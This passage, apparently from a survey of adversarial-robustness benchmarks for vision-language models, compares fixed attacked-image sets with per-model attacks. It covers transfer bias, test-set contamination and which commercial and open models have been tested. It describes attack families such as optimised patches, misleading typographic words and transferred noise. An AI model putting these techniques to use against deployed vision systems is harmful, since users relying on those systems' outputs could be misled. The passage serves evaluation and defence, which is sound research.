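None of these benchmarks includes thin lines, scattered pixels or patches with an optimised pattern, and none combines all its families in a per-image worst case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) comes closest to testing shapes. It applies geometric masks, changes of hue and brightness, and ordinary corruptions to CLIP-type encoders. Four encoders with the same architecture but different training data had different weaknesses, and the masks' success depended on their pattern, differences that a single score would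 have hidden.

Models can also fail without an attacker. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests only natural corruptions and image-processing artefacts, and finds that they can account for most of the risk of rare, severe failures. Including these corruptions alongside the restricted attacks would show whether a model that resists an optimised patch can also handle a blurred photograph.

### Fixed images or new attacks for each model

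Most of the multimodal benchmarks above use a fixed set of images, which takes much less computation than creating new attacks for each model. With 500 pictures, five attack families and four strengths, a fixed set requires 10,000 answers from each model. Computing a new attack for each case with 100 gradient steps would require a million forward and backward passes through the model. Dai and colleagues name running time as a main limitation of their benchmark, which covers only the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Fixed images can also be used to test commercial systems whose weights aren't public.

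Every model sees the same pictures, but this doesn't make the comparison fair. For optimised noise, a fixed set measures transfer from the surrogate, and the outcome depends on the attack that produced it. Two of the more than 100 transfer attacks that Wang and colleagues compared, both computed on a ResNet-50, gave these results:

| Attack that produced the images | Errors of a Swin transformer (%) | Errors of an adversarially trained classifier (%) |
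|---|---|---|
| Ten plain gradient steps | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| GRA, a method designed for transfer | 70.9 | 49.7 |

The transformer looks more robust on the first set of images and less robust on the second. The adversarially trained classifier got about 40% of images wrong under many of the attacks, but mistakes it would make without an attack probably explain much of that error rate.

Selecting natural photographs can introduce the same kind of bias. The difficult photographs that Jia and colleagues used come from ImageNet-A, a set of images kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. People recognise about 90% of them. A new model may do well on this set because its mistakes differ from those of a ResNet-50, even if it makes just as many on other photographs.

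Fixed test sets also become less useful over time. Noise computed on one encoder may stop working when developers switch to another, so scores rise even though the new encoder may be just as fragile to noise computed on it. Misleading words don't depend on a particular encoder's weights, so typographic sets should stay useful longer. But any public set can end up in training data along with its answers. To check for this, the organisers can make new pictures by the same method, with different objects and words, and compare scores on the old and new sets.

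Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same few public models that some attacks may already overfit to them.

A benchmark could test every model on a fixed set of attacked images, test models with public weights on new attacks as well, and report the two results separately. Errors on the fixed images are real errors for any model, but correct answers on them are only weak evidence of robustness. The new attacks would show how many failures the fixed set misses.

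### Which models researchers have tested

Restricted attacks on VLMs mostly use old models. Ai and colleagues, for example, published HardPatch in 2026 but tested it only on models from 2023. Using the same models makes studies easier to compare, and their public weights allow white-box attacks, but current systems have different encoders and training. Among the studies discussed so far, these are the most recent systems for each kind of change:

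| Change to the image | Most recent systems tested |
|---|---|
| Thin lines, wrinkles, projected light | LLaVA-1.6 |
| Change of pose | GPT-4o |
| Small patch | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Misleading words | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, InternVL3.5 |
| Noise added region by region | GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-VL |
| Noise over the whole image | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |

The commercial systems released in 2026 appear only in the last row, which comes from the transfer attack by Shahgir and colleagues. Two other studies from 2026 also attack recent systems with transferred perturbations. One of them, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), includes GPT-5.4. It scores attacks with a language model judge and also counts how many of the target picture's keywords appear in the answer. The keyword count is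 cruder, but it doesn't change when the provider updates the judge, so it is useful in a benchmark that runs for years.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows responses from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to selected attacked images. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. The examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) has wider coverage but involves no perturbations. It uses 904 images of situations that are easy to misread, with 3,723 questions and planning tasks, and each question has a plain and a misleading version. It tests 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and open models such as Qwen3.5. Open models of this generation would be the most useful next targets for restricted attacks, because researchers can run both fixed images and new white-box attacks on them. The difference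 between the results would roughly indicate how much fixed images understate the weaknesses of commercial systems from the same year.
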